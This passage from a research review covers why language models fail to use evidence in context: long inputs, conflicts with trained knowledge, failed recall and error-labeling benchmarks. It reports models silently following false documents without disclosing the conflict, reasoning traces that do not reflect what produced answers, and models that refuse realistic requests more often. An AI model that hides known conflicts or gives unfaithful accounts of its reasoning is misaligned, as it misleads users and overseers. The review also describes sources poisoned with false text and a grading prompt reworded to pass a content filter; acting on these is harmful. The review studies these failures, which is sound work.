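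They used four arrangements of filler. In two, essays or blank space separated the evidence from the question. In a third, the blank space came first, so the evidence was right next to the question. In the last, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The evidence and question then differed from the short version only in their position numbers, which were as far apart as if the filler were visible. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with about 30,000 tokens of filler.

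| Task | No filler | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks first | Masked filler | Exact copies, essays between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 96–97% | 11% | 48% | 77% | 47% | 83% |
| School math | 86–88% | 76% | 81% | 78% | 67% | 89% |
| Multiple choice | 63% | 39% | 43% | 44% | 42% | 97% |
| Programming | 57% | 10% | 26% | 39% | 7% | 89% |

Missing evidence can't explain these losses, because the evidence was always in the context. Distraction by the filler's content can't explain the losses that occurred with masking. In one example with 25,000 blanks, a model had to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. It used this evidence to write, correctly, that x2 equals 100, but then said that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

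Other cases are less clear because the copying test was a separate run. It shows that the model could reproduce the evidence when asked, but not that the evidence influenced the original answer, so some of the errors may still be cases of ignored evidence.

Larger models from the same period lost much less. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 80.8% on school math and by about three points or less on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 improved on school math. The published figures for Claude probably contain a mistake, because they are identical on two different tasks.

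### Whether length itself is the cause

Liu reproduced the masking effect with two other models, which lost 11 to 18 points on multiple-choice questions with 30,000 masked tokens, but argues that masking is a poor test of length because it leaves a large, empty gap in position numbers, which models never encounter in training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find a hidden code at 32,000 tokens, it scored between 96% and 99% with neutral text visible and 48% to 54% with the same text masked. Statements that resembled the evidence, including some that gave a rival code, lowered scores far more than neutral text of the same length.

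Long stretches of blank space may also be unfamiliar. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space. Each of Du and colleagues' arrangements may therefore have lowered accuracy for a reason other than length, although accuracy fell in all of them. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, and did not test visible neutral text on the multiple-choice questions beyond about 4,000 tokens.

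Better evidence comes from newer models and ordinary text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before self-contained problems, so the models didn't need any information from the extract. On 400 math olympiad problems, all five reasoning models became less accurate, by 2.5 to 9.8 points, and wrote 14% to 51% less reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash lost the least accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy did not change, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

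The models mostly seemed to stop checking their work. In one Qwen model, the extract shortened the reasoning before the first proposed answer by 12.4% and the reasoning after it by 36.1%. Rodionov and colleagues then took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with or without irrelevant text at the start of its input. The model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time without the irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote "wait" about half as often. Since the reasoning up to the cut was the same, the irrelevant text itself must have made the model less likely to continue checking.

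This experiment shows that unrelated text can change how a model reasons, but the amount of text may not be the only factor. Adding only a few hundred tokens shortened another Qwen model's reasoning by 18%, although longer additions shortened it more.

Other studies also find that models do worse with longer inputs. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports a similar trend when irrelevant text is added but the evidence stays the same. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of difficulty in logic problems. On the simplest questions, accuracy was 99.1% with a typical context of 133 tokens and 85.5% with one of about 2,600. When questions requiring different numbers of steps shared the same context, longer contexts and additional steps reduced accuracy by comparable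 amounts.

*CL-bench* (2026) finds that every model it tested did worse with longer contexts, regardless of reasoning effort. The longer contexts also contained more to learn, so length is not the only possible cause. Extra reasoning effort helped more models when contexts were long, which fits the finding that long inputs can shorten models' reasoning.

### Reciting the evidence before answering

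Du and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant evidence, then answers in a fresh context that contains only that evidence and the question. On school math problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Not all of that gain comes from the shorter input, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler. GPT-4o benefited less on a standard test with many documents. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 72.4% on one set of questions at 32,000 tokens and did not change on another set at 128,000.

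The method works only if the model copies everything it needs. If it copies clause 4 but leaves out clause 21, the fresh context lacks the exception. The model might have ignored clause 21 in the full lease, but now the clause is missing, and better reasoning in the second step cannot recover it. Keeping the original lease available for the model to search again would be safer.

When a model copies evidence into a long chain of reasoning, the original text stays in the context. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) finds that heavy copying of this kind is associated with lower accuracy in seven models at about 64,000 tokens. Harder problems may partly explain this, since they could cause both more copying and more errors.

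### What a passed retrieval test leaves open

If the assistant can quote clause 21 but still gives the tenant the wrong answer, it may have ignored the clause in the run that produced the answer, or it may be able to apply the clause correctly in a short context but not in a long one. The error therefore doesn't show that the model reasons badly in general.

An engineer can investigate this by asking the same question several times with each of three contexts: clauses 4 and 21 alone, those clauses plus enough neutral prose to match the length of the lease, and the full lease.

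| Two clauses alone | Two clauses and neutral prose | Full lease | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model misapplies the clauses even without other text |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The added length impairs the use of the clauses |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Other parts of the lease compete with clause 21 or mislead the model |

The neutral prose should be ordinary text, since blanks and masking can themselves do harm. The clauses should also stay in roughly the same positions as in the lease, or the comparison will mix the effects of length and position. Even then, a right answer in the first column doesn't prove the model would have connected the two clauses itself.

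If the model misreads clause 21 only in a long context, the error is still an inference failure. Giving the model fewer pages might help, even if training it on harder reasoning problems does not.

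## When the context contradicts what the model learned in training

A model can find a passage and read it correctly but still not follow it, because the passage contradicts its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. This is called a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers documents that contradict each other. Such conflicts are hard to classify as missing, ignored or mishandled evidence, because a model that keeps its learned answer may have ignored the document or rejected it for good reason.

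### Ignoring a document and rejecting it

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieved document that repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "yes" has followed the document and is wrong. A model that answers "no" is right, but it may have either answered from memory without using the document or compared the document with what it had learned and judged it wrong. The reply is the same in both cases, but only the second involves an inference from the document.

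Deleting the document doesn't show whether the model ignored it or considered and rejected it, because the model would probably still answer "no" in both cases. An evaluator could therefore record good judgment as ignored evidence.

Chen and colleagues prompted models to state the document's answer, state their own answer, compare the two, identify the claim behind any disagreement and then resolve it. This raised accuracy on misleading documents for Gemini 2.5 Flash and three Claude models. The researchers also inserted mistakes into the models' written reasoning, or cut it short, to test whether the final answer depended on it. Only Gemini's answers were highly sensitive to these changes, so even when a model explains why a document is wrong, the explanation may not have produced its answer.

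### Swapped names and fluent counter-evidence

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took a passage that answered a question and replaced the answer with another of the same type. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 now had it declaring war on Taiwan. They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

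$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer after the swap, and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. Models trained on questions from Google searches gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 75% for models trained on questions about news articles. Many replies gave some other answer, and the ratio leaves these out.

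*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio may mean only that the model never knew the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' selection of questions does not rule this out, because a model can answer correctly just by reading the original passage.

The models' reliance on memory came partly from training. Models relied more on memory when the passages they were trained with were less relevant, presumably because those passages had often been no help. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the memorization ratio on questions from the training set fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest on familiar questions.

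When the model kept its original answer, it was still less confident with the altered passage than with the original in 62% to 76% of cases. However, the swap had also removed the right answer from the passage, which could lower confidence by itself.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that texts with swapped names were too easy for models to dismiss. If a sentence calls London the capital of the USA but also mentions the Washington Monument, it still contains a clue that the capital is Washington. So they asked each model a question, had it write a passage supporting its own answer, and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different one. They dropped questions where a passage did not clearly support its answer, or where the model changed its answer after seeing its own passage. The model then chose one of the two answers or "uncertain".

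The models often kept their learned answers when names in the passage had been swapped, but mostly followed the fluent passages. So by 2023, studies had reached opposite findings on whether models resist documents that contradict what they learned. The result changed again when the context included passages supporting both answers, as the memorization ratios for one set of questions show.

| Passages for the learned answer | Passages for the other answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
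|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for the learned answer confirmation bias. A model could reasonably use its own knowledge to choose between two equally convincing passages, but GPT-4 had answered 48.7% of these questions wrongly without documents, so its knowledge was a poor basis for choosing here. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) had found a similar pattern when researchers swapped names in the passages. When they altered every passage, only 2% to 15% of answers still came from memory, but when they altered only some, the model leaned toward the original answer.

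### An account that reconciles the results

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these studies tested different situations. When a model sees one document and nothing else, the quality of the document matters most. When the learned answer also competes, for example because another passage supports it, how well the model knows the fact matters most. When the instructions specify which source to use, they determine the outcome.

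Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, by giving each model one sentence containing a false answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
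|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions. But the prompt in the last column warned that the document might contain errors and told the model not to use it. The result therefore shows how well models follow such an instruction, and is only weak evidence of whether they can choose the right source for a task without being told.

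There is also some evidence that models are less likely to adopt a false sentence when it contradicts a well-known fact. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 adopted the false sentence for 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best known. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives 94.6% for the well-known facts.) Three other models showed a similar difference, while Gemini's was too small to be reliable. The prompt in this test also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the drop from the first column to the second. The test didn't vary the number of documents, so that part of the account depends on earlier studies.

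The claim about document quality has the least support from the paper's experiments, which never varied document quality. Three of the models followed one bare sentence at least 97% of the time, so a more fluent document could do little better. The comparison between the 2021 and 2023 studies is also weak evidence, because the earlier models were smaller and trained specifically to answer questions from passages. Jeripity Venkata summarizes the 2021 result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but the rates Longpre and colleagues reported varied widely with the model and the training data.

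Other studies provide better evidence that quality matters. Xie and colleagues compared swapped names and fluent passages on the same models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models in *Memory vs. Context?* and found that replacing a false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median increase in probability of 0.19.

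But Fouilhé and colleagues also found large effects that the account does not predict. When they put 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, one model followed the sentence 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text often had the opposite effect in other model families. Just rewording the question changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Jeripity Venkata's three factors probably matter, but a rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to how a model will treat documents in general.

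Results from invented conflicts may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in the documents search systems retrieve, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how much models resist their context. Augenstein's group also found that documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. Most users would want the opposite, because a document that contradicts the model is more likely to be right when the fact is one that changes.

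### When a model should follow the document

The main argument for following the document is that what a model learns in training goes out of date and leaves out private information. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Argentina's men were world football champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the match should accept a report of the result. The tenant's assistant should likewise follow her lease, even if most leases it learned from had a different notice period. Learning to rely on passages can also help with ordinary questions. Longpre and colleagues found that training with altered passages raised accuracy by 7 percentage points on unaltered questions whose answers had not appeared in training.

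The argument for resisting the context is that documents can be mistaken, outdated or deliberately false. In a worst-case test by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary RAG system answered only 15.0% of questions correctly when the context stated a common misconception. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that, in its setup, a model adopted false updates nearly as readily as true ones. A system that accepts every correction is easy to keep up to date, but anyone who can add text to its sources can mislead it.

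Which answer is better depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose the model's memory is right with probability $m$, the document is right with probability $d$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the document is right rather than the memory are

$$\frac{d\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-d)}$$

If $m$ is 0.9 and the document comes from a source that is right 99% of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 in favor of the document. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the odds are about 4 to 1 against it. Neither always following the document nor always trusting memory is right in both cases. A model often has little information about where a document came from, which makes $d$ hard to estimate.

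Discarding documents that might be false is not a good solution either. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions paired with deliberately altered documents. It answered 44.7% correctly without the documents and 63.0% with them, presumably because they still contained useful information. Telling it to use the context but override claims that conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, and the step-by-step method described above raised it to 78.1%. The same model wrote the alterations, so these gains may not carry over to false documents from other sources. The instruction could also cause errors when the document is right and the supposedly established fact is out of date.

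*ReCon* (2026) proposes a training method that avoids rewarding the model for always following the documents or always keeping its learned answer. The method first tests the model on each question without documents to find out whether its learned answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the training context always includes a document that corrects it. When the answer is right, some of the contexts contain only documents that contradict it.

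### Whether models disclose the conflict

Even when a model cannot determine which source is right, it can report to the user that the sources disagree. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. They used exam questions in psychology, economics and health, keeping only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. A language model then wrote a document for each question arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

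The first experiment also used two older sets of questions. The models read a document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the justification or the reasoning trace mentioned the conflict. The models usually chose the document's answer on every set except one, whose documents made blatantly false claims. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the replies mentioned it.

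The most common failure was silent adoption, in which the model followed the document without mentioning a conflict. All five models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they flagged a conflict. Sometimes a model, usually Gemini or Qwen, flagged the conflict but still followed the document.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the reply would often not learn of it. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification than in its reasoning. When a model correctly describes the conflict in its reasoning, it has both the document and the learned fact available, so following the document looks more like an inference failure than an evidence-gathering failure. When a model follows the document without mentioning the conflict, the error is harder to classify, because the model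 may never have recalled the fact that the document contradicted.

The second experiment used realistic requests. In one, a user asked for help updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds and supplied a document that recommended draining the space around the lungs for a patient who needed fluid drained from around the heart. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents, but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. GPT-5.4 tended to carry out the request and correct the false claim, while Claude refused more often. These two were the only models less likely to carry out a request when the stakes were higher.

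Luo and colleagues had the same five models rate the documents' plausibility, with the top rating meaning that the claims agreed with established knowledge. A model that takes a false claim to be true has no conflict to disclose, so the models may have said nothing about some plausible documents because they didn't recognize the error, rather than because they recognized it and didn't report it.

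### Facts a model has stored but fails to recall

Recalling a fact from the weights can be treated as a second kind of evidence gathering. It can fail because the model never learned the fact, or because the model stored the fact but doesn't produce it when asked, much as a search engine can miss a document in its collection.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases. The researchers, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without giving them documents or search. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

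To test whether the model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appeared. In one version the model had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a direct question added to the text. They counted a fact as stored if the model passed either version. Reasoning was turned off so the model could not work out the answer from other facts.

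Four questions tested recall without showing the model the article. Two asked for the fact in the article's order (where did Oasis first play?), and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A model had to pass all four. It passed a test if more than half of its gradable responses from eight attempts were correct.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. With reasoning, they still failed on 11% to 12%.

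Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four recall tests. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) but to recall only 66% ($0.9^4$), although it was equally good at both. Results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent, so the effect is probably smaller in practice, but the published gap is still not an exact measure of the difference between storage and recall.

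Comparisons that apply the same test to different facts are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. Most models were also worse at reversed questions, but not when they could choose from a list of answers, so they could apparently recognize some answers that they could not produce.

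Models trained to reason could not directly recall some of the facts they had stored, but reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of these. It recovered 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. The facts were simple and required no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) identifies two ways this happens. Writing more tokens lets the model do more computation, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. Reasoning can therefore help a model gather evidence as well as draw conclusions from it.

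This complicates the experiments on conflicts, because a model that follows a false document may simply have failed to recall the truth. Researchers can remove the influence of memory by hiding familiar names, as Zhang and Li did with genes. *MemoReason* (2026) similarly puts fictitious names into documents while keeping the question and the necessary reasoning the same.

The disclosure study has a related weakness. Luo and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a model that can pick the right procedure from a list may not recall it while rewriting a hospital protocol. Asking the same question without answer choices or a document would help show whether the model failed to recall the fact or recalled it but didn't mention it.

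## Sorting errors by reading answers and reasoning records

A person or a language model can sort errors by reading each wrong answer, and sometimes the reasoning that came before it, and assigning a label such as "context ignored" or "context misused". This takes no new runs of the model under study, so researchers can label thousands of errors. However, the difference between ignored and mishandled evidence depends on what influenced the answer, and the model's written text may not show that.

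### Error labels in CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such labels to describe how ten models failed on *CL-bench*, the benchmark mentioned earlier. Each of its 1,899 tasks depends on new information in the context. Experts invented some of it, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and took the rest from altered documents or from obscure and very recent sources. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks without their contexts, so its parametric knowledge was of little use.

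The experts also wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, known as rubrics, for each task. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and an answer had to meet all of its task's criteria to count as a solution. The ten models solved 17.2% of tasks on average. The last two columns show how many of each model's failures received each label.

| Model | Tasks solved | Context ignored | Context misused |
|---|---|---|---|
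| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 59.7% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 58.8% | 65.8% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 60.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% |

The percentages for the two labels add up to more than 100% because one answer can have both. At least 16.8% of GPT-5.1's failures and 29.4% of Qwen's must have had both. With so many criteria per task, a model can easily overlook one rule and misapply another.

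Dou and colleagues conclude that stronger models overlook less of the context but still struggle to interpret and apply it. The table supports the first claim well. The correlation between the share of tasks solved and the share of failures labeled "ignored" is −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation for failures labeled "misused" is 0.17, which, with only ten models, is indistinguishable from no relationship. The strongest and weakest models have the two lowest rates of misuse.

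These percentages are shares of failures, and stronger models fail less often. Across all tasks, GPT-5.1 misused the context in about 47% and DeepSeek in about 52%, while GPT-5.1 ignored it in about 42% and DeepSeek in about 57%. GPT-5.1 therefore misused the context slightly less often than DeepSeek, but the difference in how often they ignored it was about three times as large.

### An omitted fact is not always an ignored one

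*CL-bench Life* (2026), a related benchmark built from everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and workout logs, defines the two labels more precisely. An answer ignores the context if it leaves out a necessary fact or constraint. It misuses the context if the model misreads a piece of information or fails to combine several pieces correctly.

The first definition is based on what the answer says, whatever caused the error. For example, when the tenant's assistant misreads clause 21, its reply never mentions the clause, so a reader would label the clause "ignored". A model may also consider a fact, wrongly decide it doesn't matter and leave it out.

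One failure on CL-bench shows how hard errors can be to sort. The context was the manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such function. But the plan it offered instead left out the mandatory request for airspace, even though its explanation mentioned an apparently related error code. The model may have overlooked the requirement, or noticed it but failed to add it to the plan.

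On *CL-bench Life*, ten models solved between 6.3% and 19.3% of the 405 tasks. Of their failures, 35% to 45% were labeled "ignored" and 76% to 84% were labeled "misused". DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested on both benchmarks, went from 66.1% ignored and 60.0% misused on *CL-bench* to 39.1% and 83.1% on *CL-bench Life*. These changes are much larger than the differences between models on either benchmark, so the proportions must depend heavily on the material or on how the labelers applied the definitions.

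Some misuse of evidence is easy to recognize. In one group chat, Alice had created the channel and set its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro took Alice to be the senior member and treated Clara as her subordinate. The model seems to have given too much weight to the evidence about Alice.

The pattern by model strength did not repeat on *CL-bench Life*. Across its ten models, the correlation with the share of tasks solved is −0.40 for "ignored" and −0.57 for "misused", and neither is reliable with so few models. If anything, stronger models had less misuse. GPT-5.5 later raised the best score to 22.2%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*.

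### Ruling out missing evidence

The designers of both benchmarks tried to put everything a model needs into the context, so missing evidence should not explain the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked this for part of CL-bench. It separated criteria about content (what the answer states) from criteria about specifications (the local rules a valid answer must follow). For example, a context might require a log to include a particular warning whenever the sequence skips an event number. A model that finds the missing number but omits the warning gets the content right but breaks the specification.

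Specifications made up 55.4% of the criteria and content 22.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. The researchers traced 95.5% of the specifications to the task or its context. Another 0.4% had no basis there, and for the remaining 4.1% the excerpt was too short to judge. Missing evidence can therefore explain very few of the broken specifications. This check did not cover the content criteria. Those rely mainly on the experts' own design and review.

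A user's question alone implied only 23.3% of the specifications. A model that looks for passages relevant to the question may therefore miss rules stated elsewhere. This may be why none of twelve methods for searching, reorganizing or rechecking the context raised GPT-5.1's solving rate by more than one percentage point.

When Zhong and colleagues instead told the model to list the specifications, its lists covered 94.4% of them. Having the model list the specifications first, check its draft against the list and repair the draft raised the share of tasks solved from 22.6% to 28.1%. Some of the original failures were therefore probably cases of ignored evidence, since making the specifications explicit was enough to correct them. But the model still broke about 18% of the specifications, while only 5.6% were missing from its lists, so it must often have listed a specification and then failed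 to follow it.

### Two sets of labels for agents

An agent's trace records the commands it ran and the text it got back, so a reader can often check whether the evidence entered the context. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 362 questions about eight collections of workplace documents, totaling 9,664 files. The agents searched the files with command-line tools and had to submit a single number. The best of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 59.4% correctly. The researchers sorted the failures into five categories, and one failure could belong to several.

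- **Incomplete inspection:** the agent skipped a required document.
- **Evidence misidentification:** it inspected the right files but took the wrong value from them.
- **Resource exhaustion:** it ran out of context, turns, time or computing resources.
- **Instruction non-following:** it ignored a stated requirement of the question.
- **Hallucination:** it invented an answer or forgot an earlier finding.

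A skipped document is missing evidence, while a wrong value from the right file could be ignored or mishandled evidence. The wrong value could also be a case of missing evidence, because an agent can search a long file for one word and print only the matching lines, so the needed value may never enter the context. A forgotten finding may well be ignored evidence, but AGORA groups it with invented answers.

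Guo and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with finding and applying evidence, not with calculation. The categories are a poor basis for that conclusion, because none of them is for calculation errors. On one question, some models multiplied a growth factor by 100 without first subtracting one, and reported growth of 151% instead of 51%. That is a clear inference failure, but it doesn't fit well into any of the five categories.

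Their experiments give better evidence that search matters. On a sample of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 54.8% correctly when it had only the relevant collection, and 38.5% when it had to search all the documents in one unsorted folder. The questions and the evidence were the same both times. The software that runs the agent also matters. GPT-5.5 ran out of resources on just over half of the questions it got wrong in the main test. On the same 104 questions, different agent software raised its accuracy to 68.3%.

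Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, use explicit rules to separate absent context from context the agent overlooked. Their system, AgentScope, divides a trace into steps and uses a language model to check whether the steps meet the conditions for any of ten types of failure. When the agent states that information is missing, the failure is "insufficient context" if the information really is absent and "context miss" if it is there. "Context miss" also applies when the agent reaches a definite conclusion without citing support.

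Both rules, as formally written, apply only if the agent says at some point that something is missing. An assistant that never received clause 21 and answered confidently from clause 4 would get neither label. The table shows the labels its reply ("The lease requires three months' notice, so you cannot leave in March") would probably get under each scheme.

| What went wrong | *CL-bench Life* | AGORA | AgentScope |
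|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant never opened the file with clause 21 | None, because the contexts are meant to be complete | Incomplete inspection | None of the context labels |
| Clause 21 was in the context but had no influence | Context ignored | Evidence misidentification | None of the context labels |
| The model misread clause 21 | Context ignored | Evidence misidentification | Possibly "wrong context", if the trace repeats the misreading |

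### How reliable the labels are

Most of the published checks concern a simpler question, which is whether an answer met a criterion. When people reviewed 100 graded answers from CL-bench, they found the grading more than 90% accurate. On *CL-bench Life*, pairs of grading models agreed in 93.0% to 94.5% of cases. But most answers fail, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

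$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 75% of cases.

In *ContextGuard*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded each criterion separately, took the majority of three verdicts and then repeated the process. The results agreed for about 92% of criteria and 97% of tasks. Agreement on tasks can be higher because an answer that misses several criteria still fails if one verdict changes. However, a small Qwen model missed at most three criteria in 48.3% of its failed tasks, so the label for a whole answer can depend on one or two details.

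Small changes to the grading procedure may also matter. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, found that OpenAI's content filter repeatedly blocked the official CL-bench grading prompt. They changed the prompt's bracket style, but could not guarantee that it would produce the same scores as the original.

None of these checks covers the labels for causes. Dou and colleagues do not explain in their main text how they assigned "ignored" and "misused", and Guo and colleagues report no agreement figure for their five categories. Zhong and colleagues had three people review 300 criteria, and the reviewers agreed with more than 90% of the unambiguous labels. But those labels described the type of requirement, not why a model failed to meet it.

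Bi and colleagues come closest to testing the diagnosis itself. They planted known faults in traces of successful runs and kept 303 cases that passed a manual check. AgentScope named the right type of fault in 42% to 46% of these cases, compared with 18% to 21% for a language model that was given a list of the types and read the whole trace at once. AgentScope got credit if any of its labels matched, which makes its score somewhat generous. The totals also combine all ten fault types, so its accuracy at separating absent from overlooked context could be higher or lower.

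Even careful labelers may disagree about which of several mistakes caused a failure. Who&When, an older collection of failed traces, generally marks the first mistake, whereas AgentScope picks the one that best explains the bad outcome. Many of AgentScope's apparent errors on Who&When were steps that came after the marked mistake in the same chain of events.

### What written reasoning adds

A reader can use a model's written reasoning to correct a label assigned from the answer alone. If the assistant wrote that clause 21 applies only after 30 June, the reader can see the misreading and change "ignored" to "misused". If it mentioned the clause and gave a reason for setting it aside, the reader can judge whether the reason was good.

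Some parts of a trace are more trustworthy than others, though. Software records the tool calls and their results, so if clause 21 appears nowhere in a complete log of the context, it was missing. But the model writes the reasoning, which is faithful only if it reflects what produced the answer.

The 2026 studies by Young, Zhang and Li, and Chen and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that a reasoning trace often does not show what influenced the answer. A model may use a passage without mentioning it, or mention a passage that had no influence, so even a careful reader of the trace cannot classify every error.

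Written reasoning is still useful for choosing what to test. If the assistant wrote that clause 21 starts after 30 June, an engineer can correct that sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer changes to "yes", the misreading probably contributed to the error. If it stays "no", the model may have reached its answer in some other way, and the engineer can try removing or changing other passages.

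## Search agents that miss evidence or fail to use it

A search agent's trace shows which documents it found, but on the open web nobody has a full list of the documents that would have helped. As a result, a reader of the trace often can't tell whether the agent missed evidence it could have found.

### A document collection with labeled evidence

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find, because each question describes its subject only through indirect clues. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) paired some of these questions with a fixed document collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen student annotators then checked that the pages justified each clue and that a person could answer the whole question from them. The 830 questions that passed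 share a collection of 100,195 documents, most of them distractors from web searches on parts of the questions.

Each question has on average 6.1 "evidence" documents, which support at least some of the clues. The annotators marked on average 2.9 of these as "gold" because they contain the final answer, sometimes implicitly. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, a list of that person's publications counts as gold.

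An agent sometimes needs more than a gold document to answer correctly. Suppose a question describes a US state through several clues and asks for its official bird. A page listing state birds contains the answer, but the agent can't use it until it works out which state the clues describe.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

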